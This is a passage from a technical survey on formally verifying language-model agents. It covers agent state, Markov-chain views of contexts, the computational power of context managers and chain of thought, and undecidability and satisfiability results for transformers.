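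This equivalence fails if the software discards part of the cache to save memory. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* compares five methods that do so, and their output matched that of the model with its full cache on only 5 to 28 percent of tokens. A proof about the full-cache model would not apply to a system that uses one of these methods, so the verified system would have to include the rule for discarding entries.

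### Random seeds and rounding

If the software draws tokens at random, the context determines only the probability of each token. A verifier can treat each draw as an uncertain input, like the wind in Lunar Lander, and leave it out of the state. It can instead make the draws predictable by adding to the state the random number generator's internal state, which is computed from a starting number called the seed.

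A fixed seed doesn't make the whole run predictable, though. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the randomness of sampling but not differences in the numerical calculation. These differences appear even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can produce different tokens depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other requests.

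The cause is rounding. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears when the sum is rounded, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers group requests into batches of varying size, and that the order in which graphics processors add numbers depends on the batch size. The resulting tiny differences pass through the model's layers and can change which token has the highest score. Once one token differs, the two runs have different contexts, so their later tokens may differ too.

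Strictly speaking, the state of an agent on a shared server includes the other users' requests, which no verifier could model. A more practical transition rule returns the set of tokens whose scores are so close to the highest that rounding could put any of them first. A proof then has to cover every token in the set. If near-ties are rare, most steps would still have only one possible token.

### Context managers, files and tools

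Two runs of a coding agent can have identical contexts but get different results when they read the same configuration file, because another program has just changed the file in one of the runs. The files therefore belong to the state. In the notation for recurrent policies, they are part of x, which the state already includes.

Unlike the angle of a pendulum, a file can serve as the agent's memory. An agent can write a note to a file and read it back hundreds of steps later, after the context manager has removed every mention of the note from the context. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) accordingly treats the active context and the persistent memory as separate resources. The context manager may also keep information outside the model's current context, such as text waiting to enter the window or a flag indicating that a summary is due.

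*Neural Paging* (2026) describes an agent's complete configuration as a control state with finitely many values, a position in the context, and the contents of the context and the external memory. This is closer to the full state than the context alone, but it is still incomplete for an agent that uses the web, because a remote service can store earlier requests. A verifier without a model of the service has to allow for every possible reply.

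### A Markov chain over contexts

Without files, tools or outside memory, the number of states is finite. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, make this precise for a language model on its own. A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one to another that depends only on the current state. In their chain, the states are all sequences of one to K tokens, where K is the context window. With a vocabulary of T tokens, the number of states is

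T + T² + … + Tᴷ

and for a large vocabulary nearly all of them come from the last term. A sequence shorter than K can move only to a copy of itself with one more token at the end. A sequence of length K loses its first token and gains a new last one.

In their toy example, the tokens are 0 and 1 and the window is 3, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states and a 14-by-14 table holds the transition probabilities. The state 01 can move to 010 or 011. The state 011 is full, so it drops its first digit and moves to 110 or 111. Two entries in each row can be nonzero, which makes 28 of the 196. The chain passes through each of the six short states at most once and then stays among the eight full ones.

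Zekri and colleagues trained a small transformer on digits that follow a simple rule: the next digit is 0 if the last three add up to an even number, and otherwise 1. A model that had learned this rule perfectly and chose greedily would have four possible loops:

- 000 → 000
- 111 → 111
- 010 → 101 → 010
- 001 → 011 → 110 → 100 → 001

Each loop is a lasso. The four states in the last loop also form an inductive invariant, so a run that starts at 001 never produces three 1s in a row. In a system this small, listing the states is enough to answer questions about runs of unlimited length.

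At realistic sizes, there are too many states to list. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 200,000 give about (10⁵)²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, compared with about 10¹⁵⁴ for the recurrent memory of sixteen 32-bit numbers. Most of these token sequences are nonsense. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones as T × bᴷ⁻¹, where T is the vocabulary size, K is the window length and b is the typical number of sensible continuations. With b = 10, that is still 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁴. A verifier also has to account for the nonsense sequences, since a web page may contain them. Using such a chain in practice would require first merging its states into a far smaller model.

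The chain also rests on two assumptions that matter for verification. The first is plain sampling at a temperature above zero, which gives every token a positive probability, so the chain can reach any full window from any state in exactly K steps. Greedy decoding removes most of these moves, as in the toy example.

Zekri and colleagues use the positive probabilities to prove that the chain approaches a single long-run distribution whatever the prompt was. After n steps, each probability is within

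(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

of its long-run value, where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Their toy model needed about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2 it had not converged after a million. For the realistic window, the probabilities of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ destinations have to add up to one, so ε is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the bound is useless for any run that could take place.

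The other assumption is that the model never stops. When the window is full, the chain deletes the oldest token and continues. An actual model can end its output, and *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) represents this with an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but not leave. If the stop token has a positive probability in every state, every run eventually stops with probability one, so the long-run distribution puts all its probability on the stopped state and none on text.

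For an agent, the chain would also need to include tool results, which the model doesn't choose. An agent that deleted its oldest tokens first would soon lose its instructions, so agents manage their contexts differently.

### What summaries and queues can compute

Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, proves that any language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite automaton. Text outside the window can change this, depending on how the agent uses it. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that the context manager influences what such a system can compute more than the transformer does.

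They describe a fixed system by a triple (T, D, C). T now stands for the transformer, which turns the content of the window into probabilities for the next token. D is a deterministic rule that chooses a token, such as greedy choice. C is the context manager, and it keeps a text r that may be longer than the window. At each step, the system computes

w = C_w(r), y = D(T(w)), r′ = C_r(y, r)

The manager selects the window's content w from r, the model produces the token y, and the manager updates r. The transformer, its window and its numerical precision stay the same for every input. The state is r together with any internal variables of C.

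The definition puts no limit on C. If the manager can run Python programs, the system can compute anything a computer can, even with a useless transformer. Cui and colleagues therefore study managers that can do little more than move a few tokens at a time to or from a stored string.

Their first case is a manager that summarises. If the text doesn't fit in the window, the manager gives the model the first K − 1 tokens and an instruction to summarise them. The summary replaces those tokens, and more of the input moves into the window. Cui and colleagues prove that a Turing machine can simulate this in constant space. The machine reads the input once from left to right. Its work tape needs K cells for the window and a fixed number more for the arithmetic of one decoding step, however long the input is. A machine with constant space can recognise only what a finite automaton can.

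A system of this kind can't, for example, reliably tell whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal. By the time the second string arrives, the system retains only as much about a long first string as fits in the window. The window has finitely many possible contents, so two different first strings must lead to the same contents, and the system then treats them alike.

A finite automaton is the best case for verification because every question about reachable states is decidable in principle. Cui and colleagues mention Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as programs that summarise in this way, but their result covers only the loop of model and summary. A coding agent that also writes files has memory that the summary doesn't limit.

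The second case has a misleading name, because an "appending" manager in this paper treats the text as a queue. The model reads the first K tokens, then the manager adds the new token at the back and deletes the token at the front. This differs from how Codex adds tool results to its prompt. It also differs from the ordinary sliding window, where the model ignores the beginning of a long input, as *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) points out, whereas with a queue the model eventually reads everything.

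Each step removes one token and adds one, so the queue stays at the length of the original input, n. A Turing machine can therefore simulate the system in space proportional to n. Cui and colleagues also prove the converse, that a queue and a two-token window can simulate any Turing machine with linear space. Their proof relies on *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), which showed how such a queue can imitate the moving head of a Turing machine.

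The trick is to mark one symbol as the head's position. Suppose the queue is a b c\* d, where the star is the mark. At each step the model sees the first two symbols and outputs a copy of the first, with a star only if the second has one:

a b c\* d → b c\* d a → c\* d a b\* → d a b\* c

After three steps every symbol is still there, and the mark has moved from c to b. Moving the mark in the other direction is much slower. The construction takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps, which is about a billion for a queue of 1,000 symbols. These results concern what is possible in principle and are not a practical way to compute.

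If the model may sometimes output two tokens in one step, the queue can grow without limit, and the system can simulate every Turing machine. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, as 2,027 rules for a queue, and found a system prompt with which Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied all of them correctly under greedy decoding. Lewandowski and colleagues reduced the rules to 1,857 and did the same with a Llama 4 model. Untrained networks with random weights also applied the rules correctly once a separately trained encoder and decoder translated the symbols.

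These experiments completely verify a trained language model on a very narrow task. Every context consists of the same prompt and two symbols, so a few thousand checks cover every context that a rule can apply to. By induction, every step of every run is then correct, provided that the same context always gives the same token. Changes in batching can make the token vary. Even a proof that every step follows the rules may not show whether a run reaches a given state, because the verified system can run any program and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts.

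### Stacks and rewritable memory

Many agents fit a level between the finite automaton and the Turing machine. Viriyasuthee considers agents that split a task into subtasks, finish each one and return to the task above it, without rewriting earlier results. If each task can have only a limited number of subtasks, such an agent is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack where it can reach only the top item. Viriyasuthee places ReAct, a widely used pattern that alternates reasoning and tool calls, at this level. Standard algorithms decide reachability for pushdown automata even though the stack has no size limit. An agent with this structure would therefore be easier to verify than one with free access to memory, although its finite part would still be enormous.

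An agent that looks up its own past results gains the full computational power of a Turing machine if it has an unlimited supply of labels for them. In Viriyasuthee's analysis, a lookup adds no computational power if its query comes only from the finite context, as in common retrieval systems.

External memory that the agent can read and write has the same effect more directly. The proof in *Neural Paging* divides the tape of a Turing machine into fixed-size blocks and stores each under an address. It brings blocks into the context as the machine needs them, so the context stays small while the memory grows.

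| Where the text is kept | What carries over between steps | Computational power |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window over the last K tokens | At most K tokens | Finite automaton |
| Summaries | At most K tokens, plus input not yet read | At most a finite automaton |
| Nested subtasks, earlier results fixed | A stack of unfinished tasks | Pushdown automaton |
| Queue, one new token per step | As many tokens as the input had | Turing machine with linear space |
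| Queue, sometimes two new tokens per step | A string that can grow without limit | Turing machine |
| External memory with reading and writing | A store that can grow without limit | Turing machine |

### Results that seem to contradict each other

In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove that a transformer that periodically summarises its own reasoning can simulate Turing machines. Cui and colleagues prove that a summarising system is no more powerful than a finite automaton. Both theorems are correct, and they do not contradict each other because they concern different objects.

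Brösamle and Eckstein fix a limit on the memory that the Turing machine may use, and then construct a transformer for that limit. The depth and width of the transformer grow with the logarithm of the limit, and its context has to hold a summary of everything on the machine's tape. A higher limit requires a larger transformer. Their theorem is about a family of models, while Cui and colleagues keep one model and let the input grow. A Turing machine with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many configurations, so each single member of the family is a finite automaton after all. (Whether proofs with growing windows should count as Turing completeness is part of a dispute about chain of thought.)

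A finite automaton can still solve problems that need a long search. Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by trial and error, with a summary after every 512-token segment. One model solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, each of which would take between one and nine million tokens of reasoning without summaries. It had trained only on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens. The search uses the same amount of memory for easy and hard puzzles, so only the number of segments changes.

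Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, seem to disagree with Schuurmans and colleagues. They prove that a single transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, even if it can write out its reasoning at any length. Their transformer attends to the whole text at once instead of through a window, and its position codes eventually repeat because they have a limited number of digits. Once the input contains enough copies of the same block, adding a certain number of extra copies doesn't change the output. Such a model can't compute 1 + 1 + … + 1 for every number of ones, because it eventually gives the same answer for two different sums. In the queue of Schuurmans and colleagues, the model reads only two symbols at a time, and the long string is stored outside it. The extra power comes from that string and from the program that moves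 it along.

Qiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents. They define an agent with unlimited memory, one transformer that decides what to do next, another that carries it out, and simple tools that fetch and store text. For every Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that gives the same outputs, performing one step of the machine in each turn of its loop. The tools run in linear time and don't depend on which machine the agent imitates, so the agent's power doesn't come from a tool that already contains the answer. Viriyasuthee's weaker result for ReAct is compatible with this, since ReAct agents can't rewrite what they have stored.

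All of these theorems concern what a suitably built transformer could do. Qiao and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions. Their agent kept the expression in memory and replaced one operation at a time with its result. With GLM4.5-air, it got 83 percent right, compared with 73 percent when the model had to answer in a single response. Even with a large enough memory, the agent made mistakes in individual steps. Of its 216 failures, 66 came from wrong arithmetic in a single operation and 60 from doing the operations in the wrong order.

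### The context compared with a hidden state

The context resembles a hidden state in the most important respect, which is that the model needs no other record of the past. If the cache is complete and decoding is greedy, the context determines the next token, apart from rounding. The whole agent also needs its files and whatever the context manager stores, just as a recurrent policy needs the state of its environment. In this sense, the agent fits the form r(o, h) = (a, h′), and a verifier can unroll it for a fixed number of decoding steps.

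Unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, the context has no fixed size. Bound propagation would have to track more ranges with every token, and an inductive invariant would have to contain strings of many lengths. Such an invariant might be the set of all contexts in which a successful login comes before any access to customer data.

A recurrent policy also overwrites its memory at every step, whereas the context keeps its old tokens and adds new ones. As long as the context only grows, it never returns to an earlier value, so lasso search cannot find a repeated state. An agent that runs the same failing command fifty times appears to be stuck in a loop, but its context now records fifty failures, and the model may react differently to the fifty-first. However, the growing record makes some properties easier to state. For example, a person can read directly from the text whether the agent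 has logged in, but may not know where to find that information in a vector of 32 numbers.

A recurrent policy's hidden state and a language model agent's text also hold different kinds of values, though both memories are finite on a computer. The entries of a hidden state are numbers, and nearby values usually have similar effects, so a verifier can often cover every value between 0.2 and 0.3 with one range. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, and tokens 500 to 600 may have nothing in common. A verifier therefore has to list the allowed tokens at each position or put ranges around the vectors that the model computes from them. Models that reason in continuous vectors instead of text would be closer to recurrent policies in this respect.

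When a context manager replaces the conversation with a summary, it restores two of the missing features, because the summary has a maximum length and each new one overwrites the last. The summary is the part of a language model agent that most resembles a hidden state. A verifier could treat everything between two summaries as a single step and look for an invariant, which here is a set of summaries that no step can leave, whatever the tools return. Such a step is about 512 tokens long in the Sudoku experiments, but it could be hundreds of times longer in an agent with a 200,000-token window. The invariant would also have to include the files.

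## What chain of thought adds to a transformer's power

Between two summaries, an agent's model may generate thousands of tokens, each of which becomes part of the context for the next. The tokens it generates before answering are its chain of thought. A transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only a limited class of problems. With a long enough chain of thought, and under assumptions that researchers dispute, it can carry out any computation. This makes verification harder, because a proof about an agent has to cover whatever the model might compute along the way.

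### The limit on a single decoding step

A transformer has the same number of layers for every input, and a longer text only gives each layer more positions to process. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain why this keeps one decoding step within TC0, whose circuits have a fixed depth and can use majority gates. Each operation in a layer corresponds to a small circuit. Attention needs majority gates because it averages up to n numbers, where n is the length of the input. Each layer becomes a circuit of fixed depth, and because the number of layers is fixed, the whole transformer does too.

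The argument assumes logarithmic precision, meaning that the number of bits in each value grows no faster than the logarithm of n. That is enough to number the positions, since 20 bits can distinguish about a million of them. At fixed precision, where the number of bits per value is constant, the transformer is weaker still. It stays within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, so it can't determine whether most of its input bits are 1.

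Tracking a ball under moving cups seems to be outside TC0. Suppose the ball starts under the first of five cups, and the task is to find it after a list of n swaps. Going through the list takes one step per swap. A quicker method combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. This still takes about log₂ n rounds, and a transformer's number of layers doesn't increase with n. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, can't solve this problem for every n. Unlike the TC0 limit on transformers, this is unproven, and nobody has even proved that TC0 is smaller than P.

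### One token for each state

A finite automaton with five states, one for each position of the ball, solves the cup problem easily. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by writing down one state per decoding step. With four swaps, the chain of thought develops like this:

| Latest token | Swap that attention retrieves | New token |
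|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cups 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Cups 2 and 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Cups 3 and 4 | 5 |
| 5 | Cups 3 and 5 | 3 |

At each step the model needs the current state, which is the token it has just generated, and the next swap. To find the swap, it has to count the states it has written so far and attend to the input position with the same number.

It gets the count from an average. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over i tokens, and a start marker has the value 1 while all the others have 0, the result is 1/i. An input token can compute its own position this way, and a generated token can compute its place in the chain. The model then rescales the vector (1, 1/i, −1, −1/i) to length one. Multiplying all four entries by i doesn't change the direction, so the result is

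φ(i) = (i, 1, −i, −1) / √(2i² + 2)

The product of φ(i) and φ(j) is 1 if i = j and less than 1 otherwise, so the matching position gets the highest attention score. Once attention has retrieved the swap, a small feed-forward network looks up the new state in a table with 50 entries, one for each combination of the five cups and ten possible swaps.

The construction depends on small differences between products. For positions 2 and 3 the product is 0.99, but for positions 1,000 and 1,001 it differs from 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which takes around 40 bits to represent. The theorem therefore assumes hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, and a precision that grows with the length of the text.

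Each decoding step is still in TC0. The extra power comes from running the network n times in sequence, with a token carrying the result of each run to the next. Here the model works exactly like a recurrent policy that observes a swap and keeps the last token as its memory.

### Simulating a Turing machine

The tape of a Turing machine doesn't fit into one token, and copying it at every step would make the chain very long. Merrill and Sabharwal instead let each token record the machine's new state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction its head moved. The model can reconstruct any part of the tape from these records.

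For example, suppose the head starts at cell 0. The machine writes a and moves right, writes b and moves right, then writes c and moves left. The moves sum to 1, so the head is now at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote b, so it reads b. Attention can find both the sum and the latest matching step. If the head has never visited the cell, it reads the input symbol there, or a blank if there is none. The feed-forward network then applies the machine's rule, and the model outputs the record of the next step.

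Simulating t steps of the machine this way takes t tokens, plus the tokens for the answer. The trace is a complete log of the computation, and nothing in it is overwritten, so the context grows with the machine's running time even if the machine keeps reusing a few cells.

### The main theorems and their assumptions

Pérez and colleagues gave the first proof that transformers can simulate every Turing machine, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Their transformer used hard attention, numbers of unlimited precision and a position code that included the position number itself. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that an ordinary transformer can't represent a number that grows without limit, because it rescales its vectors in every layer.

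Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer of constant size can solve arithmetic problems and systems of equations by writing out a derivation. Each step makes the problem slightly simpler, as in 2 × (3 + 4) + 1 = 2 × 7 + 1 = 14 + 1 = 15.

Merrill and Sabharwal generalised this to all problems with a yes-or-no answer. Let TIME(t) contain the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, and CoT(t) those that some transformer can solve with a chain of thought of length proportional to t. Then, apart from logarithmic factors on the right,

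TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left half follows from the simulation above. The right half holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in about (n + t)² operations. It processes n + t tokens, and for each one it reads the stored keys and values of up to n + t positions.

The power a chain adds therefore depends on its length. With about log n tokens, the model can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with logarithmic memory. With n tokens, it can simulate every finite automaton, but it can't solve any problem that needs more than linear memory. With polynomially many tokens, it solves exactly the problems in P.

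The right half of the theorem covers any weights, including those of a trained model, as long as precision is logarithmic. The left half only shows that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. It also requires hard attention that averages over ties, a rule that no position attends to itself, and a slightly generalised form of the usual rescaling.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues study transformers with fixed precision and vectors whose length grows with log n. They prove that T tokens of reasoning are enough for these transformers to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In their experiments, chain of thought greatly improved the accuracy of shallow transformers on composing permutations (the general form of the cup problem), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits.

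### The window as memory

In all of these results, the model can attend to everything it has written. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, limit attention to the last s tokens and use fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters. Their transformer has one layer with one attention head. Its window works as a queue, in which each new token pushes out the oldest. The head reads the oldest token, and the feed-forward network combines it with the current state to produce the next token.

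They prove that, for any s that is at least n,

WINDOW(s) = SPACE(s)

WINDOW(s) contains the problems that such transformers can solve with a window proportional to s, and SPACE(s) contains those that a Turing machine can solve with a tape proportional to s. A window polynomial in the input length gives all of PSPACE. Merrill and Sabharwal obtain only P for chains of polynomial length, but here the chain may be exponentially long, because the window's contents can change exponentially many times before they repeat. Simulating a machine that runs for t steps on s cells takes a chain of about t × s tokens.

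### Proofs for softmax attention

Real transformers use softmax, which gives every token some weight. A fixed model's attention scores have a limited range, so in a long enough text even the most relevant token gets little weight. If its score is 2 higher than every other token's, it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as each of them, but in a text of 100,000 tokens that is less than 0.01 percent of the total.

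Qiao and colleagues show that in an L-layer transformer with unlimited precision, changing one token other than the last changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the input length n grows. But changing a single digit can change the result of a calculation, so no fixed transformer of this type can do arithmetic at every length and keep the correct token ahead of the others by a constant margin. The effect may be negligible at lengths in current use. For example, if the most relevant of 100,000 tokens scores 20 higher than each of the others, it still gets 99.98 percent of the attention weight.

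Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid the dilution by multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the length of the text. A score difference of 2 then gives one token n² times the weight of another, which is enough to dominate a text of any length. Their transformers simulate counter machines, whose memory is a few whole numbers that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. Each token in the chain of thought represents a change to the counters, and attention adds up the changes. Counting is enough if the input contains only one kind of symbol. In ordinary text the order also matters, so the transformer needs information about relative positions.

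Jiang and colleagues also show that an idealised training procedure could learn these computations from inputs of limited length and perform them correctly at every length. This makes their result more relevant to trained models than an existence proof alone, although actual training differs from the idealised procedure.

The table compares the assumptions. For the last row, Kolaitis and Sengupta give the precision as logarithmic and Cui and colleagues as unlimited.

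| Result | Attention | Precision | Text within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Hard | Unlimited | Everything so far |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Hard, averaging over ties | Logarithmic | Everything so far |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed, with longer vectors for longer inputs | Everything so far |
| Li and Wang | Hard | Fixed | The last s tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax with scores multiplied by log n | Logarithmic or unlimited | Everything so far |

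### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A model can also reason without choosing a token at every step. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes continuous-thought models, in which the vector the network computes at one position becomes the input at the next. A looped transformer applies the same layers several times to the vectors at all positions before it outputs anything.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a reasoning problem as a network of small calculations, some of which use the results of others. A chain of thought does one calculation per token. A looped transformer can simultaneously do every calculation whose inputs are ready, because its vectors can hold many results at once. For example, combining 64 swaps in pairs takes 63 calculations, which a looped transformer can do in six rounds.

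Their experiments show the same pattern. On composing 64 permutations, a looped transformer scored 0.8 percent with four loops, about chance for 120 possible answers, and 100 percent with six. Chain of thought also scored 0.8 percent with 16 tokens and needed 32 to reach 100 percent. On arithmetic expressions, four loops gave 99.4 percent accuracy and 64 chain-of-thought tokens gave 82.5 percent. However, a loop takes more computation than a token because it recomputes every position. The theorems also allow larger models for longer inputs.

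Chain of thought has an advantage over vector reasoning on problems that benefit from randomness. Sampling tokens lets a model run randomised algorithms, for instance to estimate how many solutions a logic puzzle has. Vector reasoning without sampling is deterministic. Xu and Sato prove that if randomised algorithms are as superior on some of these problems as researchers suspect, deterministic vector reasoning can't match chain of thought on them.

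For a given input, a looped transformer is a recurrent network in the strict sense. Its state has a fixed size, each loop overwrites it, and unrolling L loops gives an ordinary transformer with L times as many layers. Methods for recurrent policies therefore fit it better than they fit a model that writes text. But the intermediate vectors have no inherent meaning as text, as *Ulterior Motives* points out, so nobody can check them against a rule about what the reasoning may contain.

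The length of the visible text is also an unreliable measure of how much a looped transformer has computed. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) constructs one that carries out L steps of a simulated machine for each token, where L is the number of loops. With 100 loops, 10,000 tokens could represent a million steps. The construction assumes the right values are already in the attention cache at the start.

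Zhou and Lu also mention that, with sliding windows in general, the cached values at each position already contain information from earlier positions. A model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens can therefore depend on up to 32 × 4,095 + 1 = 131,041 positions. The tokens in the window don't fully determine what such a model does next, so its state must also include the cache or the older tokens.

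### From Turing completeness to undecidability

If a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, it seems that no verifier can answer every question about it. The argument has four steps.

1. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine and every input, whether the machine eventually stops. This is the undecidability of the halting problem.
2. For every Turing machine there is a transformer with chain of thought that simulates it and outputs the token "done" exactly when the machine stops.
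3. The proofs are explicit enough for an algorithm to build this transformer from a description of the machine.
4. Suppose a verifier could always decide whether a given transformer, on a given input, eventually outputs "done". To find out whether a machine stops, one could build the corresponding transformer and run the verifier on it. This would solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists.

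Using a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, gives the stronger conclusion that there is a single transformer for which no algorithm can answer the question for all prompts. Hosseini and colleagues' proof for recurrent policies works the same way, except that the unlimited storage is in the digits of the memory instead of a growing text.

A sound verifier can still prove individual properties of such transformers. With a limit on the number of tokens and greedy choice, one can settle the question for a single prompt by running the model. (Questions about all possible prompts can be undecidable even without a chain of thought.)

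Cui and colleagues reject the second step for models in use. A Turing machine is one fixed device that accepts inputs of any length, whereas in these proofs some part of the transformer has to grow. If the model attends to its whole history, its window must hold n + t tokens after t steps. Logarithmic precision requires more bits as the text gets longer. In their review, every proof about a transformer on its own let the window grow with the problem, and only two kept the precision constant. They conclude that the proofs describe a family of models, one for each length. They compare this to circuits, which each accept inputs of only one length, so that solving a problem in P takes a separate circuit for each length.

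A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision. If it chooses tokens greedily and drops the oldest token when the window is full, every run therefore either stops or is a lasso, meaning that it eventually enters a cycle and repeats it forever. Halting is decidable because an algorithm can run the model until it either stops or repeats a state. This doesn't apply to an agent with unlimited external memory.

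The members of such a family can be very similar, though. In Li and Wang's construction, the learned parameters stay the same as the window grows, and only the position code changes, according to a simple formula. Programmers likewise call a language Turing complete even though every computer that runs it has limited memory. Still, Cui and colleagues are right that an undecidability theorem for unlimited windows doesn't apply to a model with a fixed one.

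One can reply that a finite system of this size is no easier to verify in practice. A 200,000-token window has roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, and a computer checking 10¹⁸ of them per second would cover fewer than 10³⁶ in the age of the universe.

Li and Wang's theorem gives this reply stronger support than a large number alone. Because a transformer with a polynomial window can solve any problem in PSPACE, predicting its final answer is at least as hard as the hardest of those problems. If PSPACE is larger than P, as most researchers believe, no algorithm can predict the answer in polynomial time for every such transformer and input.

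However, the size of the state space and the PSPACE result both describe the worst case. Engineers verify computer chips with far more states than anyone could list by exploiting the regular structure of the design. A trained transformer might also have structure that a verifier could use, but the theorems don't show whether it does.

In a finite system, every property that always holds has an inductive invariant that one could in principle write down. But if a model's chain of thought can grow without limit, any sound verifier must fail to prove some true statements of the form "this model never outputs that token".

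### How far a long chain can be shortened

A verifier could save a great deal of work if it could compute the last token of a chain without going through the others. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers have no general shortcut of this kind:

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

For every ε > 0 and every reasonable function r that is at least n, there are problems that a transformer can solve with r^(1+ε) tokens but that no transformer can solve with a number of tokens proportional to r. The proof uses Merrill and Sabharwal's assumptions, including logarithmic precision, and a few additional technical ones.

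A much weaker version follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which says that Turing machines can solve more problems given sufficiently more time. A Turing machine can simulate a transformer with a chain of length t in at most about t³ steps. Machines with t⁹ steps can solve more problems than machines with t³, and transformers can simulate those machines with t⁹ tokens. Chains of length t⁹ are therefore more powerful than chains of length t.

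Le and colleagues reduce the gap by padding the input. Suppose, for contradiction, that n tokens were always as good as n^1.5. Take a problem that needs n² tokens, which is a million for an input of length 1,000. Adding 10,000 asterisks makes the input about 11,000 symbols long. A million is roughly 11,000^1.5, so by assumption about 11,000 tokens would be enough to solve the padded problem. A transformer given the original input could write the asterisks itself and then solve the padded problem, using about 21,000 tokens in total. This is less than 1,000^1.5, or about 31,600, so n^1.5 tokens would be as good as n². Repeating the argument eventually makes n tokens as good as n⁹, which contradicts the weaker version.

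The hierarchy theorem doesn't identify any everyday problems that need long chains, but *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives three. It uses a simplified model in which only a constant amount of information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part. In this model, deciding which of two symbols is more common, finding three numbers that sum to zero in modular arithmetic, and deciding whether a graph contains a path between two points all require a number of tokens at least proportional to the input size. The restriction on information matters because a transformer with logarithmic precision can find the more common symbol by averaging, without any chain of thought.

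The time hierarchy theorem also limits verifiers that aren't transformers. If an algorithm could find the last token of every chain of length t in t^0.9 steps, for chains much longer than the input, then every problem solvable in t steps would be solvable in about t^0.9, because a transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine in t tokens. The theorem rules this out. Directly simulating the transformer takes about t² steps, so a better general method might reduce this towards t, but not far below it. A verifier can still do better in particular cases, such as when it finds that a deterministic chain is a lasso.

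## Which questions about transformers can be decided

Jiang and colleagues proved that a softmax transformer with a long enough chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. No algorithm can therefore answer every question about what such a transformer will eventually write. For several kinds of transformer, no algorithm can answer verification questions even about a single decoding step. The step always finishes after a fixed number of layers, but a verification question covers every allowed context.

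### Satisfiability

Suppose a model checks configuration files and should accept a file only if a number directly follows every occurrence of the word "port". To verify that the model meets this requirement, one looks for a file that breaks the rule but that the model accepts. If no such file exists, the property holds.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) uses an example of this kind to introduce the satisfiability problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given transformer T accepts any input, meaning that T(w) = 1 for some input w. Other papers call this non-emptiness, because the question is whether the set of accepted inputs is non-empty. The definition also fits a language model if "accept" means that the next token is a particular one, such as the token that begins a delete command.

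Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any context produces a given token, is a special case of almost every verification task. A tool that can decide this for contexts of a given kind must also handle the case where every context is allowed. The same problem arises in a proof by inductive invariant. To show that no step leaves a set I of contexts, a verifier must check whether any context in I produces a token that leads out of I. Explaining a model's decisions can also involve satisfiability. For example, showing that a spam filter rejects every message containing certain warning words requires ruling out an accepted message that contains them all.

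### How attention checks a grid

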